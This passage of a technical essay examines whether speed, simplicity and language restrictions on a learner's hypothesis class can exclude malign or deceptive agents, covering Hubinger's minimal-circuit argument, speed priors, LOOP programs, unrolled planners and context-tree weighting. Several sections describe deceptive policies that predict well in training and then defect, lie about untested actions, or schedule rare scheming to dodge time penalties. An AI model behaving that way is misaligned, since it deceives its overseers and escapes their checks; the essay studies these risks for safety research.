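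Even where the bound applies, it limits the total error, not when the errors occur. Suppose the honest theory takes 5,000 bits and a malign one takes 4,990, and both predict a billion observations equally well. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the malign theory. At the next observation, the malign theory gives the true outcome a probability of zero. The learner gives it about 1/1,025 and so loses ten bits, well within the 5,000 that the bound allows. This error rules out the malign theory, but the one bad prediction may already have decided something important. As the objector points out, an agent can wait as long as it likes for such a moment. It can also lie about the results of an action that nobody is likely to take, because no observation would expose the lie unless somebody took that action. The objector offers perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds rule out such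 agents, and the proposer's reply only refers back to the bound.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A strict time limit excludes agents that need a simulated universe to evolve in. Christiano asked whether selecting for efficiency would also exclude compact agents, specifically whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain an agent that solves it only as a means to some other end. He suspected that it can't, because such an agent has to work out that it should predict well, and a circuit that predicts without this reasoning would be smaller. An agent waiting for an opportunity also has to check whether the opportunity has arrived. This is hard to prove, though, because the agent's scheming might be thoroughly mixed with the useful calculation, or even encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure could remove it even if a smaller circuit exists.

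In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. He treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, probabilities for the starting state and for each move between states, and a reward at every step. A policy chooses an action in each state, and V_T(π) is the expected total reward of policy π on task T.

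Suppose there are n tasks, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward across them is at least B. Hubinger assumes that this circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. For example, each task might be to label a new image given some labelled ones, so that the smallest general solution is to train a classifier on the labelled images. He also assumes that for one of the tasks, T_bad, the search finds a deceptive policy.

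Now combine the collection into a single task, T*. It begins by choosing one of the n tasks at random, and then follows that task's rules and rewards, with no way to cross into another. The expected reward is therefore the average

V_T*(π) = (1/n) · Σ V_T(π)

and a circuit earns B on T* exactly when it averages B over the collection. The smallest circuit that does so is π_learn by definition. Whenever T* begins with T_bad, π_learn finds and runs the deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit for a single task is deceptive.

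The merging step is sound, but a commenter observes that it uses no fact about deception and would work for any other property of a policy. It also doesn't require the circuit to perform a search. The argument depends on the assumptions about π_learn and T_bad, and Hubinger replies that the search makes them plausible. A fast search need not look for fast policies. It will probably find whichever policies are easiest to reach, and these tend to be simple, so the search inside the circuit again favors simple policies.

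Another commenter doubts that the smallest circuit would search, since storing the finished policies would save the work of finding them. This is probably right for a small collection of tasks, and Hubinger agrees that a lookup table would be smaller at first. Suppose a stored policy takes 10,000 gates and a general learner takes ten million. The learner is then smaller than the table once there are more than 1,000 tasks. If each task comes with 1,000 bits of training data, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tasks, and no table could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The commenter still suspects that a circuit might handle the tasks that actually occur with a set of good heuristics, without either a table or a full search. Nobody has settled this, and Hubinger notes that the example does not apply directly to real machine-learning systems.

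Simulated civilisations remain excluded under his argument. The inner search is part of the circuit, so a circuit with 10¹⁵ gates cannot run a search that takes 10¹²⁰ steps, and any agent it finds must be compact.

An obvious fix is to make the inner search prefer fast policies too. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts. One models the inner search as dovetailing, with L new programs added after every K steps, but the model's behaviour was too discontinuous to give useful insight. Another restricts circuits to trees, which avoids some of the difficulty, but trees cannot express many interesting solutions.

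### Combining speed with simplicity

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues for penalizing both program length and running time. It compares an honest planner with two deceptive ones. The first deceptive planner stores the goal of its current task, as the honest planner does, plus a test for whether it is still in training, such as checking whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. It is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest planner, so both penalties favor the honest one. The second stores only a very simple goal of its own. Each time it runs, it has to work out that it must first do well in training, and then what the task requires. It is shorter than the honest planner but slower.

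Whether the slower, deceptive planner is favoured depends on how running time is weighed against program length, which the post doesn't specify. Suppose that storing the task's goal takes 200 bits, and that working it out instead raises the running time from a million steps to a billion. Under Kt, the deceptive planner saves 200 bits of length and the extra time adds only ten, so it scores 190 bits better than the honest planner. Kt's logarithmic penalty would favour the honest planner only if the deceptive one took more than 2²⁰⁰ times as long. With a penalty of one bit per million steps, the extra time adds 999 bits, and the honest planner scores 799 bits better. Hubinger adds in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a deceptive planner with a memory can work out the goal once and look it up afterwards, which removes most of the time penalty.

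The effect also depends on whether the penalty applies to the longest run or the average one. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports Paul Colognese's argument that a limit on the maximum leaves spare time on easy inputs, which an agent can use to scheme, whereas a penalty on the average counts every wasted step. But penalizing the average does little to stop an agent that rarely schemes. If a typical prediction takes a million steps and the agent uses an extra billion on one prediction in a million, the average rises by only 1,000 steps, or 0.1 percent. A maximum of ten million steps per prediction would prevent that plan, so a designer would probably want both rules.

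### Planners that are the quickest way to predict

None of these penalties excludes a planner whose planning improves the predictions, such as one in a theory that predicts a strong chess player's moves. If the planner's search takes a billion steps, it adds about 30 bits under Kt. A per-gate penalty adds much more, but it also heavily penalizes rival theories, because they need either an enormous table or a similar search.

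The same can happen with a deceptive player. Suppose a learner trains on someone's games in order to beat them later. The opponent knows this, so they play the training games in a misleading style and plan to change it when the games start to count. An accurate and efficient theory of the opponent's moves might have to include the deception, because the deception helps produce those moves. But if a smaller description of the misleading style also predicts the training games, the smallest circuit will contain that description, and the learner will lose once the style changes.

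Simulating a person takes much more computation than simulating a chess player's moves, which makes it difficult to choose a time limit. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain, though the figure could be off by several orders of magnitude. At that rate, simulating the person who thinks for a year in a sealed room takes about 3 × 10²² operations. Ajeya Cotra estimated, also in 2020, that simulating all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history would take around 10⁴¹ operations, not counting the physical world around them. A limit of 10³⁰ steps would therefore allow a program that simulates the person in the room but exclude one that reruns evolution. It would also allow a malign agent, written directly into the program, that thinks for as long as the person does.

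## Languages without recursion

A designer could choose a language in which every program halts, instead of using a time limit to stop slow programs as they run. Such a language is therefore not Turing-complete. The usual way to make one is to remove recursion, which lets a function call itself, along with loops that have no set end. This would rule out the ten-line planner as written, because both of its functions are recursive.

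### Three kinds of repetition

People describe at least three very different kinds of language as non-recursive. In a straight-line language, a program is a list of instructions that the machine carries out once each. In a language with fixed bounds, a program can repeat a block of code, but the programmer has to write the number of repetitions into the text, as in "repeat 1,000 times". In a language with computed bounds, the program can calculate that number before entering the loop. Nothing inside the loop can change the number, so the loop still ends.

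The table shows how much text each kind of language needs to make a program run for a long time, excluding the code inside the loop. The 76-bit figure comes from a program shown below.

| Language | To allow 10¹² steps | To allow 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 10¹² instructions | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ instructions |
| Fixed bounds | a 40-bit number | a 65,537-bit number |
| Computed bounds | at most 76 bits | 76 bits |

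When one fixed loop is nested inside another, their bounds multiply and the lengths of the written numbers add. A program therefore needs about log₂ T bits of text to allow T steps, however its loops are arranged. Levin's Kt adds the same amount for running time, so a run of 10¹²⁰ steps again adds about 399 bits. If the language lets a program compute its loop bounds, the program can avoid even these extra bits.

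### First-order and higher-order probabilistic languages

Van de Meent and colleagues build their textbook around two small languages. The first, which they call first-order, has functions, if-statements, random draws and observations. A function can call only functions that appear earlier in the program, so it can never call itself. Every loop count has to be a constant, because a program that could use any expression as a loop count might draw an unlimited number of random values. As long as the built-in operations halt, a compiler can work out before the program runs the maximum number of steps it will take.

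Loops in this language are only shorthand for repeated code, and the compiler unrolls them, replacing each loop with copies of its body. One of the book's examples is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random at each step and each state produces an observation. The program has 16 observations and a loop of 16 rounds, which becomes 16 copies of the loop's body. Eight rules, one for each type of expression, then turn the program into a finite causal graph with a node for each random draw and each observation.

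Any calculation between two draws becomes part of a node's mechanism, and the compiler copies each function's text into every place that calls it. A theory in which a robot has a random goal and plans its next move could therefore compile to a graph with two nodes, the goal and the move, with the whole planner inside the move's mechanism.

Even without loops or recursion, a short program can use functions to run a long computation. If a program defines 40 functions and each one after the first calls the previous one twice, a single call to the last function leads to about half a trillion calls to the first. A language that bans loops and recursion is therefore straight-line only if it also bans functions.

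The book's higher-order language adds recursion and lets functions take other functions as inputs. The method that turns first-order programs into graphs never finishes on some higher-order programs, because their graphs would have infinitely many nodes. Inference has to run the program repeatedly instead, which works because each run that finishes makes only finitely many random draws.

Recursion makes some useful theories possible. A program can sort data into clusters without limiting the number of clusters, or keep drawing values until one meets a condition. Another of the book's programs generates random arithmetic formulas and tests them against data. Each part of a formula is a digit with probability 0.4, the variable x with probability 0.3, and an operation on two further parts with probability 0.3.

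Limiting recursion to 20 levels would remove almost none of the formulas that the formula program generates. Each part of a formula leads to 0.6 further parts on average, and the chance that a formula goes more than 20 levels deep is at most 2 × 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 14,000. The same limit would keep planners that look up to 20 moves ahead.

### Loops and recursion in Stan

BUGS, an older language for statistical models than Stan, comes close to being a first-order language. Its loops only declare repeated parts of a graph, and van de Meent and colleagues consider its models essentially equivalent to those of their first-order language. Stan is not a first-order language, though it is easy to mistake for one because many Stan programs are short lists of distributions.

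Stan is much less restricted. According to the *Statements* chapter of its reference manual, a loop runs its instructions in order and can give a variable a new value in every round. The bounds of a for loop can be variables. A while loop continues for as long as its condition holds, so "while (1)" runs forever unless something inside it breaks out. Stan also allows recursion. Functions can call themselves or one another, according to the manual's *User-Defined Functions* chapter, and the user's guide chapter of the same name gives an example function that raises a matrix to the power n by calling itself with n − 1.

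Stan does fix the number of unknowns that a model infers before the model starts calculating, because a program must declare them in a separate block that cannot contain instructions. This rules out a direct version of the theory with an unlimited number of clusters, but it still allows planners, because a Stan function can work out a robot's best move and the model can then compare it with the move the robot made. Requiring theories to be written in Stan would therefore not ban recursion.

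### What sixteen instructions can do

*The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes a language with computed loop bounds and five instructions. Its registers store whole numbers of any size. An instruction can copy one register to another, add 1 to a register, set a register to zero, start a loop, or end one. "LOOP X" repeats the code up to its matching END, and the number in X when the loop begins sets how many times it repeats.

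LOOP programs always halt, and they compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. This class includes addition, powers, the nth prime number and practically every other function that people use. The standard example of a computable function outside it is one that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928, which eventually grows faster than any function a LOOP program can compute.

The following program has 16 instructions, counting the second line five times. All registers start at zero.

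```
T = T + 1
N = N + 1        (five times)
LOOP N
  E = 0
  E = E + 1
  LOOP T
    LOOP E
      E = E + 1
    END
  END
  T = E
END
```

The innermost loop doubles E. The middle loop does this T times, starting from E = 1, so E ends up as 2^T, which the program then copies into T. The outer loop repeats this five times, taking T from 1 to 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and finally 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The program takes 76 bits, using three bits for each instruction type and two for each register name. Adding another copy of the second line takes five more bits and increases the result to 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶).

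A further loop can now repeat any block of code T = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ times. This number has 19,729 digits, whereas Lloyd's limit on the number of operations in the history of the universe has 121, so no simulation of practical interest would run out of steps.

Meyer and Ritchie also describe how one loop can run another program. They turn each instruction of the original program into a small block with a flag, and put all the blocks inside a single loop that repeats T times. A block acts only if its flag is set, and then sets the flag of the next instruction to run. They use this method to rewrite deeply nested LOOP programs with less nesting, but it also works for programs that have jumps and might never halt. A LOOP program built this way can therefore run an interpreter for a universal language for T steps.

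The effect on the prior follows as it did for interpreters in general. Give LOOP an extra instruction that tosses a coin, and let L be the length-weighted mixture over its programs. Let M_T be the mixture over the programs of a universal language, with every run cut off after T = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps. Then for every string x

L(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_T(x)

where c is 76 bits plus the length of the interpreter and its loop. A malign program that needs fewer than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps keeps its place in the class and loses at most c bits. Honest theories that go through the interpreter lose the same number.

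This is consistent with the earlier point that a check on source code can exclude agents only if the language cannot express an interpreter, because that condition is necessary but not sufficient. LOOP cannot express an interpreter for all LOOP programs. Suppose it could, and let I(p, x) be the result of running program p on input x. Then LOOP could also express D(p) = I(p, p) + 1, and running D on its own text would give D(D) = D(D) + 1, which is impossible. But LOOP can express an interpreter that stops after 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, which is enough for an agent.

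A designer might try to limit how deeply loops can nest. A limit of two excludes the program above, which nests three deep, but the programmer can get under the limit by replacing the outer loop with five copies of its body. That version has 41 instructions and takes 195 bits. Meyer and Ritchie show that the nesting depth gives an upper limit on running time, though not a very useful one. They remark that a program that really needs seven levels "might just as well contain an infinite loop".

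A deeply nested program can still be fast. For example, a program that sets T to zero and then wraps a very slow computation in "LOOP T" finishes at once. Meyer and Ritchie prove that once loops nest three deep or more, no algorithm can always tell whether a program runs faster than its nesting indicates. A checker that judges programs by their nesting depth therefore has to reject some harmless, fast programs.

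LOOP has no instruction for leaving a loop early, so the machine would run all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ iterations even if the simulated program finished after ten steps. Total functional languages such as Agda and Rocq, which mathematicians use to check proofs, do not have this problem. They allow a function to call itself only if some input gets smaller each time, such as a list that loses its first item. A programmer can satisfy this rule by adding a counter that goes down by one at every call, and the function can still return as soon as it has an answer.

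### Unrolling a planner

A planner that looks a fixed number of moves ahead needs neither recursion nor computed bounds. In the ten-line planner, the function that chooses a move with four moves left uses the choice with three left, and so on down to one. A programmer can write four separate pairs of functions, each calling only the pair before it, as the first-order language requires.

Suppose a robot can move in four directions around a warehouse with 1,000 squares, arranged in rows of 40, with edges that wrap around. It scores a point whenever it stands on square 500. A tree search that looks ten moves ahead tries all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves.

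Many of these sequences pass through the same squares, so value iteration needs far less work. Let V_k(s) be the best possible score over k squares, starting with square s itself. Then V₀(s) = 0 and

V_k(s) = r(s) + max over moves a of V_(k−1)(next square after a)

where r(s) is 1 on square 500 and 0 elsewhere. Each round compares four moves on each of the 1,000 squares, so ten rounds take 40,000 updates. The robot then moves to the neighbouring square with the highest V₁₀. In Python, with s as the robot's current square and m as its move, the planner is:

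```
v=[0]*1000
for k in range(10):v=[(s==500)+max(v[(s+d)%1000]for d in(-40,-1,1,40))for s in range(1000)]
m=max((-40,-1,1,40),key=lambda d:v[(s+d)%1000])
```

All the program's loops have fixed bounds. It is 148 characters long without line breaks, or 1,184 bits at eight bits per character. Increasing its lookahead from 10 moves to 99 would not make it longer, because both numbers have two digits.

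Without loops, the programmer can use the tree search and write a function for each number of moves left. The function for two squares, for example, is:

```
def f2(s):return(s%1000==500)+max(f1(s-40),f1(s-1),f1(s+1),f1(s+40))
```

Together, nine such functions, a shorter one for the last square, and the line that picks the move take 681 characters, or 5,448 bits. Each further move adds 68 characters and makes the program run four times as long.

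If the language has no functions either, the programmer must write out all 40,000 updates. Each update must refer to one of the 1,000 values from the previous round, which takes 10 bits, so the program is at least 400,000 bits long. Writing out the tree search takes more than a million bits, even at one bit per sequence.

How much these lengths matter depends on what else could predict the robot's moves. On an open floor, the rule "head for square 500" is shorter than every version of the planner. If the warehouse has shelves arranged so that no simple rule works, the two shorter programs need a map of the shelves, which adds 1,000 bits, plus a little code not counted in the table. The alternative is to list the robot's move from every square. With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, so the list takes 2,000 bits for one goal, and every new goal needs a new list.

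| How the planner is written | Length in bits | Prior weight | Goals before it is shorter than the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | 2,184 | 2^(−2,184) | 2 |
| With functions but no loops | 6,448 | 2^(−6,448) | 4 |
| Value iteration written out | at least 400,000 | at most 2^(−400,000) | at least 201 |
| Tree search written out | at least 1,048,576 | at most 2^(−1,048,576) | at least 525 |

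The versions of the planner have very different prior weights, but with a lot of data, each ends up favored if the robot's goals vary enough, since a goal could be on any of 1,000 squares. A theory can gain at most two bits per move over random guessing, so the written-out value iteration needs at least 200,000 observed moves to overtake the theory that the robot moves at random, while the version with loops needs about 1,100.

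Unrolling also works for computations other than planning. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer proved in 1979 that any computation of T steps on a Turing machine has an equivalent circuit of about T log T gates. The machine's position in memory depends on the data, so the simplest conversion copies every memory cell at every step, which takes about T² gates. Pippenger and Fischer first rearrange the machine so that it visits the cells in the same order for every input. This multiplies the number of steps by about log T, but each step then needs only a few gates in a known place. A computation of 10¹² steps becomes a circuit of about 4 × 10¹³ gates, times a constant that depends on the machine, instead of 10²⁴. A ban on recursion therefore cannot exclude any computation with a known time limit. It can only make the text longer, and the increase is large only in a language without reuse.

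### A ban on nested inference

Planners written in probabilistic languages often use nested inference, which means running inference inside a model. The outer model describes what an observer sees, and the inner one describes how an agent in the outer model reasons. A designer could ban nested inference but still allow recursion.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, use the technique to model people who think about what others are thinking. In one example, Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés but cannot contact each other. Each knows which café the other prefers. Alice imagines where Bob will go and conditions on ending up in the same place, while her imagined Bob does the same with an imagined Alice.

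Suppose that, without considering each other, Alice would choose the first café with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and Bob with probability 0.45 (9 to 11). If Alice considers only Bob's preference, her odds for the first café become 4 × 9/11, or about 3.3 to 1. If her imagined Bob also thinks about her, the odds become (36/11)², or about 10.7 to 1. With eight levels of this reasoning, they reach about 13,000 to 1.

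All eight levels of nested inference therefore reduce to a loop that starts with odds of 1 and multiplies them by 36/11 eight times. A checker that looks for nested inference would find none in this loop. Whether the loop still simulates two agents is debatable, but it makes exactly the same predictions as the nested inference.

The replacement is nearly as easy whenever the inner model has finitely many outcomes. The program can list them, give each a weight and divide by the total. For the ten-line planner, the probability of move a is

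P(a) = e^(100·u(a)) / Σ_b e^(100·u(b))

where u(a) is the expected score of move a and b runs over the three possible moves. This takes one short loop. The warehouse planner doesn't use inference at all, and its three lines are shorter than the ten-line planner, though the two programs are in different languages and solve different problems.

If the inner model has infinitely many outcomes, the program can run it many times with ordinary random draws and average the results, but this introduces an error. Suppose somebody can stay in, which is worth 0, or go out, which is worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The better option is worth 0, but a program that simulates K outings and takes the larger of 0 and their average will overestimate this value by about 0.4/√K on average. That is 0.4 for one simulated outing and 0.04 for a hundred. Running the outer model more often does not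 reduce the error, so K has to grow as well. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* found that existing systems gave inconsistent estimates for nested models, and it sets out conditions under which the estimates converge.

The same paper gives agents who reason about other agents as an example of a model that could not be expressed without nesting. That is true of many standard modelling tools, but even without nesting, a general-purpose language can express the finite cases exactly and the others approximately. A malign agent would be no less of a concern if the approximation made it misjudge its options by a few percent.

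In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) propose a restricted language whose rules exclude nested inference. To stop programs from inflating their own scores, the language lets them observe each data value only once. The researchers acknowledge that nested inference can break this rule for legitimate reasons, but describe this as uncommon in practice. Under the ban, legitimate theories about how people reason would be harder to write and would need the same workarounds as planners.

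### When code cannot be reused

A language without loops, functions or any other way to reuse text restricts agents if the prior penalizes length. A program then grows with every step of the computation, as a causal graph does when written out node by node. An agent that thought for one minute at Carlsmith's estimated speed of the human brain would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, each written out separately. The warehouse planner needs only 400,000 bits, so this restriction does not exclude it.

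In a language without recursion, a theory that applies one rule many times becomes long because it must write the rule out each time. For example, a standard model of an epidemic divides a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and updates these three numbers every day with three short equations. A loop would keep the theory the same size however long the epidemic lasts, but writing out each update at 20 bits adds 60 bits a day. If the only data are daily case counts, recorded to about one part in a thousand, each day supplies at most 10 bits of evidence. The theory therefore grows at least six times as fast as the evidence for it, and never overtakes a theory that treats the counts as random, even if its predictions are perfect. Models of weather, planetary orbits and compound interest have the same problem.

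Programs for modern statistical models also get longer when code can't be reused. One example in van de Meent and colleagues' book is a small neural network with 141 unknown weights and offsets, all drawn from the same distribution. The book's version defines them with a few nested loops. Without reuse, the program needs 141 separate instructions, and a network with a billion weights would need a billion.

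A compromise is possible because the book's first-order language has two kinds of loop. The foreach loop applies the same code to many items independently, while the construct called loop passes the result of each round to the next. A designer could keep foreach but ban loop, along with functions, which can pass results along in the same way. The number of consecutive stages in a computation would then depend on the length of the program's text, while each stage could process any number of items.

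Under this rule, data from many cities would justify the length of the epidemic theory. Two years of daily updates take about 44,000 bits, but the same text now applies to every city, and 1,000 cities could supply up to 7.3 million bits of evidence. The warehouse planner also stays short, since each of its ten rounds is a foreach over the squares. With the round copied ten times, the program is 777 characters, or 6,216 bits. A program simulating a civilisation that takes 10²⁰ consecutive rounds to evolve would need 10²⁰ copies of that civilisation's laws.

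Conditioning could undo this protection. For example, a program could specify a million steps of the Game of Life on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. One foreach draws all 10¹² cells of the history at random, and another rejects the history unless every cell follows from its neighbourhood at the previous step. For any starting pattern, exactly one history survives, so the program has specified it in a few lines without passing anything from one round to the next. The theory's weight depends on how the learner treats the rejected histories. If they count against the theory, its weight roughly halves for each cell and becomes negligible. If the learner rescales the surviving histories to a total probability of one, the theory loses no weight. The designer can avoid the problem by letting programs condition only on real data, as Karwowski and colleagues' rules require.

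## Model classes too small to hold a planner

Even a language without loops, functions or recursion can express an unrolled planner. A designer can exclude planners by allowing only theories that look up frequencies in a table. Context-tree weighting, a compression method from the 1990s, predicts with such a class and computes the average over all the theories in it exactly.

### Counting what follows each context

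*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) predicts each bit in a stream from at most the previous D bits. Each model in its class is a tree that sorts the recent past into contexts and gives each context a probability that the next bit is 1. In one example with three contexts, that probability is 0.1 after a 1, 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00, regardless of any earlier bits.

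The learner has to estimate these probabilities, so it counts the zeros and ones that have followed each context. After a zeros and b ones, its probability that the next bit is a 1 is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

A context without data gets one half. After ten zeros and no ones, another zero gets 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

The learner also has to find the right tree. If D is 1, there are only two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, and each starts with a weight of one half. Suppose the data are 01010101, preceded by a 1.

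| Tree | Counts | Probability of the data | Probability that a 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | four zeros, four ones | 0.00107 | 0.5 |
| Uses the last bit | after 1: four zeros; after 0: four ones | 0.0748 | 0.9 |

In the tree that uses the last bit, the same bit has followed each context four times. The estimator gives those four bits a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 35/128, so the probability for both contexts together is (35/128)², or about 0.0748. The odds in favour of this tree are now 70 to 1, so the learner gives the next zero a probability of (70 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/71, or about 0.894.

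There are 677 trees when D is 4, and each further level roughly squares the number, which makes about 2^616,000 trees when D is 20. The learner never lists them. It keeps a node for each context that has occurred, and for each node s it computes

P(s) = ½ · E(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s)

where E(s) is the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits that followed s, and 0s and 1s are the contexts that reach one bit further back. Nodes at the maximum depth use E(s) alone. The value at the root is the exact mixture over all the trees. In this mixture, a tree's prior halves for every branching point and for every leaf above the maximum depth. A new bit changes only 21 nodes when D is 20, one for each context length from 0 to 20.

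The learner loses little by not knowing the tree in advance. In Willems and colleagues' example with three contexts, the true source gives a particular sequence of seven bits a probability of 0.0060. A learner with D = 3 gives it 0.0029, a loss of about one bit.

### What a table can record about an agent

A table of 20-bit contexts has up to 1,048,576 leaves, enough to record what the warehouse robot did on every square. The learner can then predict the robot's moves wherever it has seen them before. It predicts these planned moves just by looking up two counts and dividing. None of its hypotheses compares moves by their results, so the class contains no agent-simulating program as long as the learner is predicting data from outside.

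A learner could also generate data by sampling bits and feeding them back in as context. A table with 20-bit contexts then acts as a machine with 20 bits of memory, which might be enough for a toy planner. Longer contexts add memory, but the tree grows very quickly. The tree would have to look about 100 bits back to run Rule 110, the universal system with three parents per cell, on a ring of 100 cells. It would have to branch on every bit in between, so it would need at least 2⁹⁸ leaves, each of which gives the next bit a probability of one half until data reaches it.

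The same design blocks a planned late change of behaviour, because a tree has no clock and identifies its current situation only by the last 20 bits. Any change would have to depend on one of these contexts. If the context has occurred many times, its counts keep the prediction close to past frequencies. For example, after 1,000 zeros and no ones, the leaf gives a one a probability of 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005.

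If the context is new, the leaf gives a one probability one half. The estimator averages over all the probabilities the leaf could have and weights zeros and ones symmetrically. A theory in which the new context triggers a one therefore has the same weight as a theory in which it triggers a zero, and the two cancel. The mixture combines this estimate with those from shorter contexts that have data. In a universal class, such theories need not cancel, because a simulated agent can work out which answer would suit it.

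Restricting the model class does not stop agents outside the learner from influencing its predictions. If the data contain many messages in which flattery comes just before a request for money, a table with long enough contexts will learn to predict the request, and it will reproduce the trick if somebody uses it to write messages. An opponent at rock-paper-scissors can also play rock a thousand times and switch when the stakes go up. The table's prediction will then fail just as badly as if one of its own hypotheses had planned the switch.

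### An agent built on context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a working approximation to AIXI that uses context trees to predict the agent's next observation and reward. A separate planner samples possible futures from these predictions and picks the action with the best average result.

Removing agents from the theories does not stop the whole system from being an agent, because this planner is ordinary code outside the model class. The agent relied on the planner in one test problem, where it had to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, stand up, and then open the other door. It earned an average of 3.97 per step with the full planner and −0.97 with a simpler one that compared only first moves and continued each simulation at random.

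The agent matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison by Veness and colleagues. It also came close to the best possible score in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which good players bluff, but it needed five million rounds of interaction to do so. Its opponent played a fixed optimal strategy. A bluff in such a strategy is a bet made with a set probability on a weak hand, so a table can predict it without representing any reason for it.

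The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Each turn took 26 bits to record, so a 96-bit context covered fewer than four turns. These were respectable results in 2010, before neural networks learned to play Atari games from the screen.

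### Tables and neural networks on text

Any predictor that gives probabilities for the next symbol can also compress data, because a symbol with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Compressed size therefore measures how well a program predicts. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the decompression program and a compressed gigabyte of English Wikipedia.

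*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces this file to about 323 megabytes, or 2.6 bits per byte of text. The leading entry as of September 2026, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97 megabytes, or 0.78 bits per byte. Gzip looks for repeated strings and does not use context trees, so the comparison is only a rough guide. A good context-tree program would probably compress the file to a size between these two.

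Tables do badly on text because they learn about each long context separately. A context of 12 characters has 2⁹⁶ possible values, and a gigabyte of text can fill at most eight billion of them. A hundred occurrences of "the doctor examined the patient" do very little to improve a table's predictions for "the vet examined the horse". The table can fall back on shorter contexts, but those leave out most of the sentence.

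Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, compare human text with text generated by language models, using context trees with contexts of 20 bits, or two and a half bytes. They fitted one tree to human text and another to the output of Plaid, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Encoding human text with the Plaid tree took only 0.085 bits per byte more than encoding it with the human tree. Franca and Tong warn that this small difference shows only that the texts match locally, because the trees cannot capture a story or an argument.

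### Learning when the true theory is missing

If people plan and the class contains no planners, the true theory of what people do is outside the class. A Bayesian learner still has to divide all its weight among the theories it has. Veness and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. Let μ be the true process, w the prior weight of a theory ρ, and Dₙ(μ‖ρ) the extra loss, measured in natural logarithms, that ρ can expect over n observations compared with μ. The mixture's total expected squared error is then at most

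min over ρ of [ ln(1/w) + Dₙ(μ‖ρ) ]

If μ is in the class, its extra loss is zero, so the total error stays below a fixed limit no matter how much data there is. If even the best theory in the class has a little extra loss on every observation, the bound grows with n and allows errors to continue forever.

The learner can be very confident even when all its theories are wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories put the chance of heads at 25 and 75 percent. Each toss shifts the odds between them by a factor of three. After 10,000 tosses the odds have typically shifted by about 158 bits, so the learner is almost certain of one theory. A large enough excess of the opposite result in later tosses can make it almost certain of the other.

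Context trees avoid this mistake because they estimate the coin's bias, but their limited memory can lead to a similar one. Suppose a source tosses a fair coin 30 times, repeats those 30 results in the same order, and then starts again with new tosses. Half the bits are perfectly predictable. But the result to copy is 30 places back, so the last 20 bits carry no information about the next one. A learner with 20-bit contexts will become almost certain that the data are pure coin tosses. Compared with a program of a few lines, it loses half a bit per observation, or 500,000 bits over a million observations. A 30-bit context would include the result to copy, but the table would then have about a billion leaves to fill.

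A poor fit does less harm in a class of tables than in a universal class. The learner keeps making the same mistakes, but the class contains no malign theory that could gain weight as a result.

### Approximations that never agree

Neth's result that computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior need not converge applies to these tables too. It rests on an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, outputting the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

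For a table that ignores the past, the recipe produces the sequence 010101... The table counts equal numbers of zeros and ones but cannot capture their alternation. A learner that can also use the last bit assigned probability 0.894 to the next zero after only eight bits, and this probability approaches 1 with more data. The two learners' predictions therefore never converge, even on the same data. The same recipe can also construct a sequence that the better learner fails to predict.

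Solomonoff priors come to agree because each gives some weight to every possibility that the others give weight to. A computable approximation may give zero probability to a sequence that another can learn, and the two can then disagree more as the data come in. A designer could insist on approximations that all rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this rules out some computable patterns in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. Choosing a class without planners also assumes in advance that something simpler can predict the people in the data well enough.

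### Can a learner predict people without representing their plans?

There is a good case that a table of frequencies can predict people well, since much of what they do is habit. The Kuhn poker result shows that a table can even handle strategic behaviour if the same situations keep coming up. Willems and colleagues report that a later version of their method, with no limit on the length of contexts, eventually reaches the lowest possible loss per symbol on any stationary and ergodic source. Roughly, a source is stationary and ergodic if its statistics stay the same over time and show up in any long enough record. With enough data from such a source, a planner would have no advantage.

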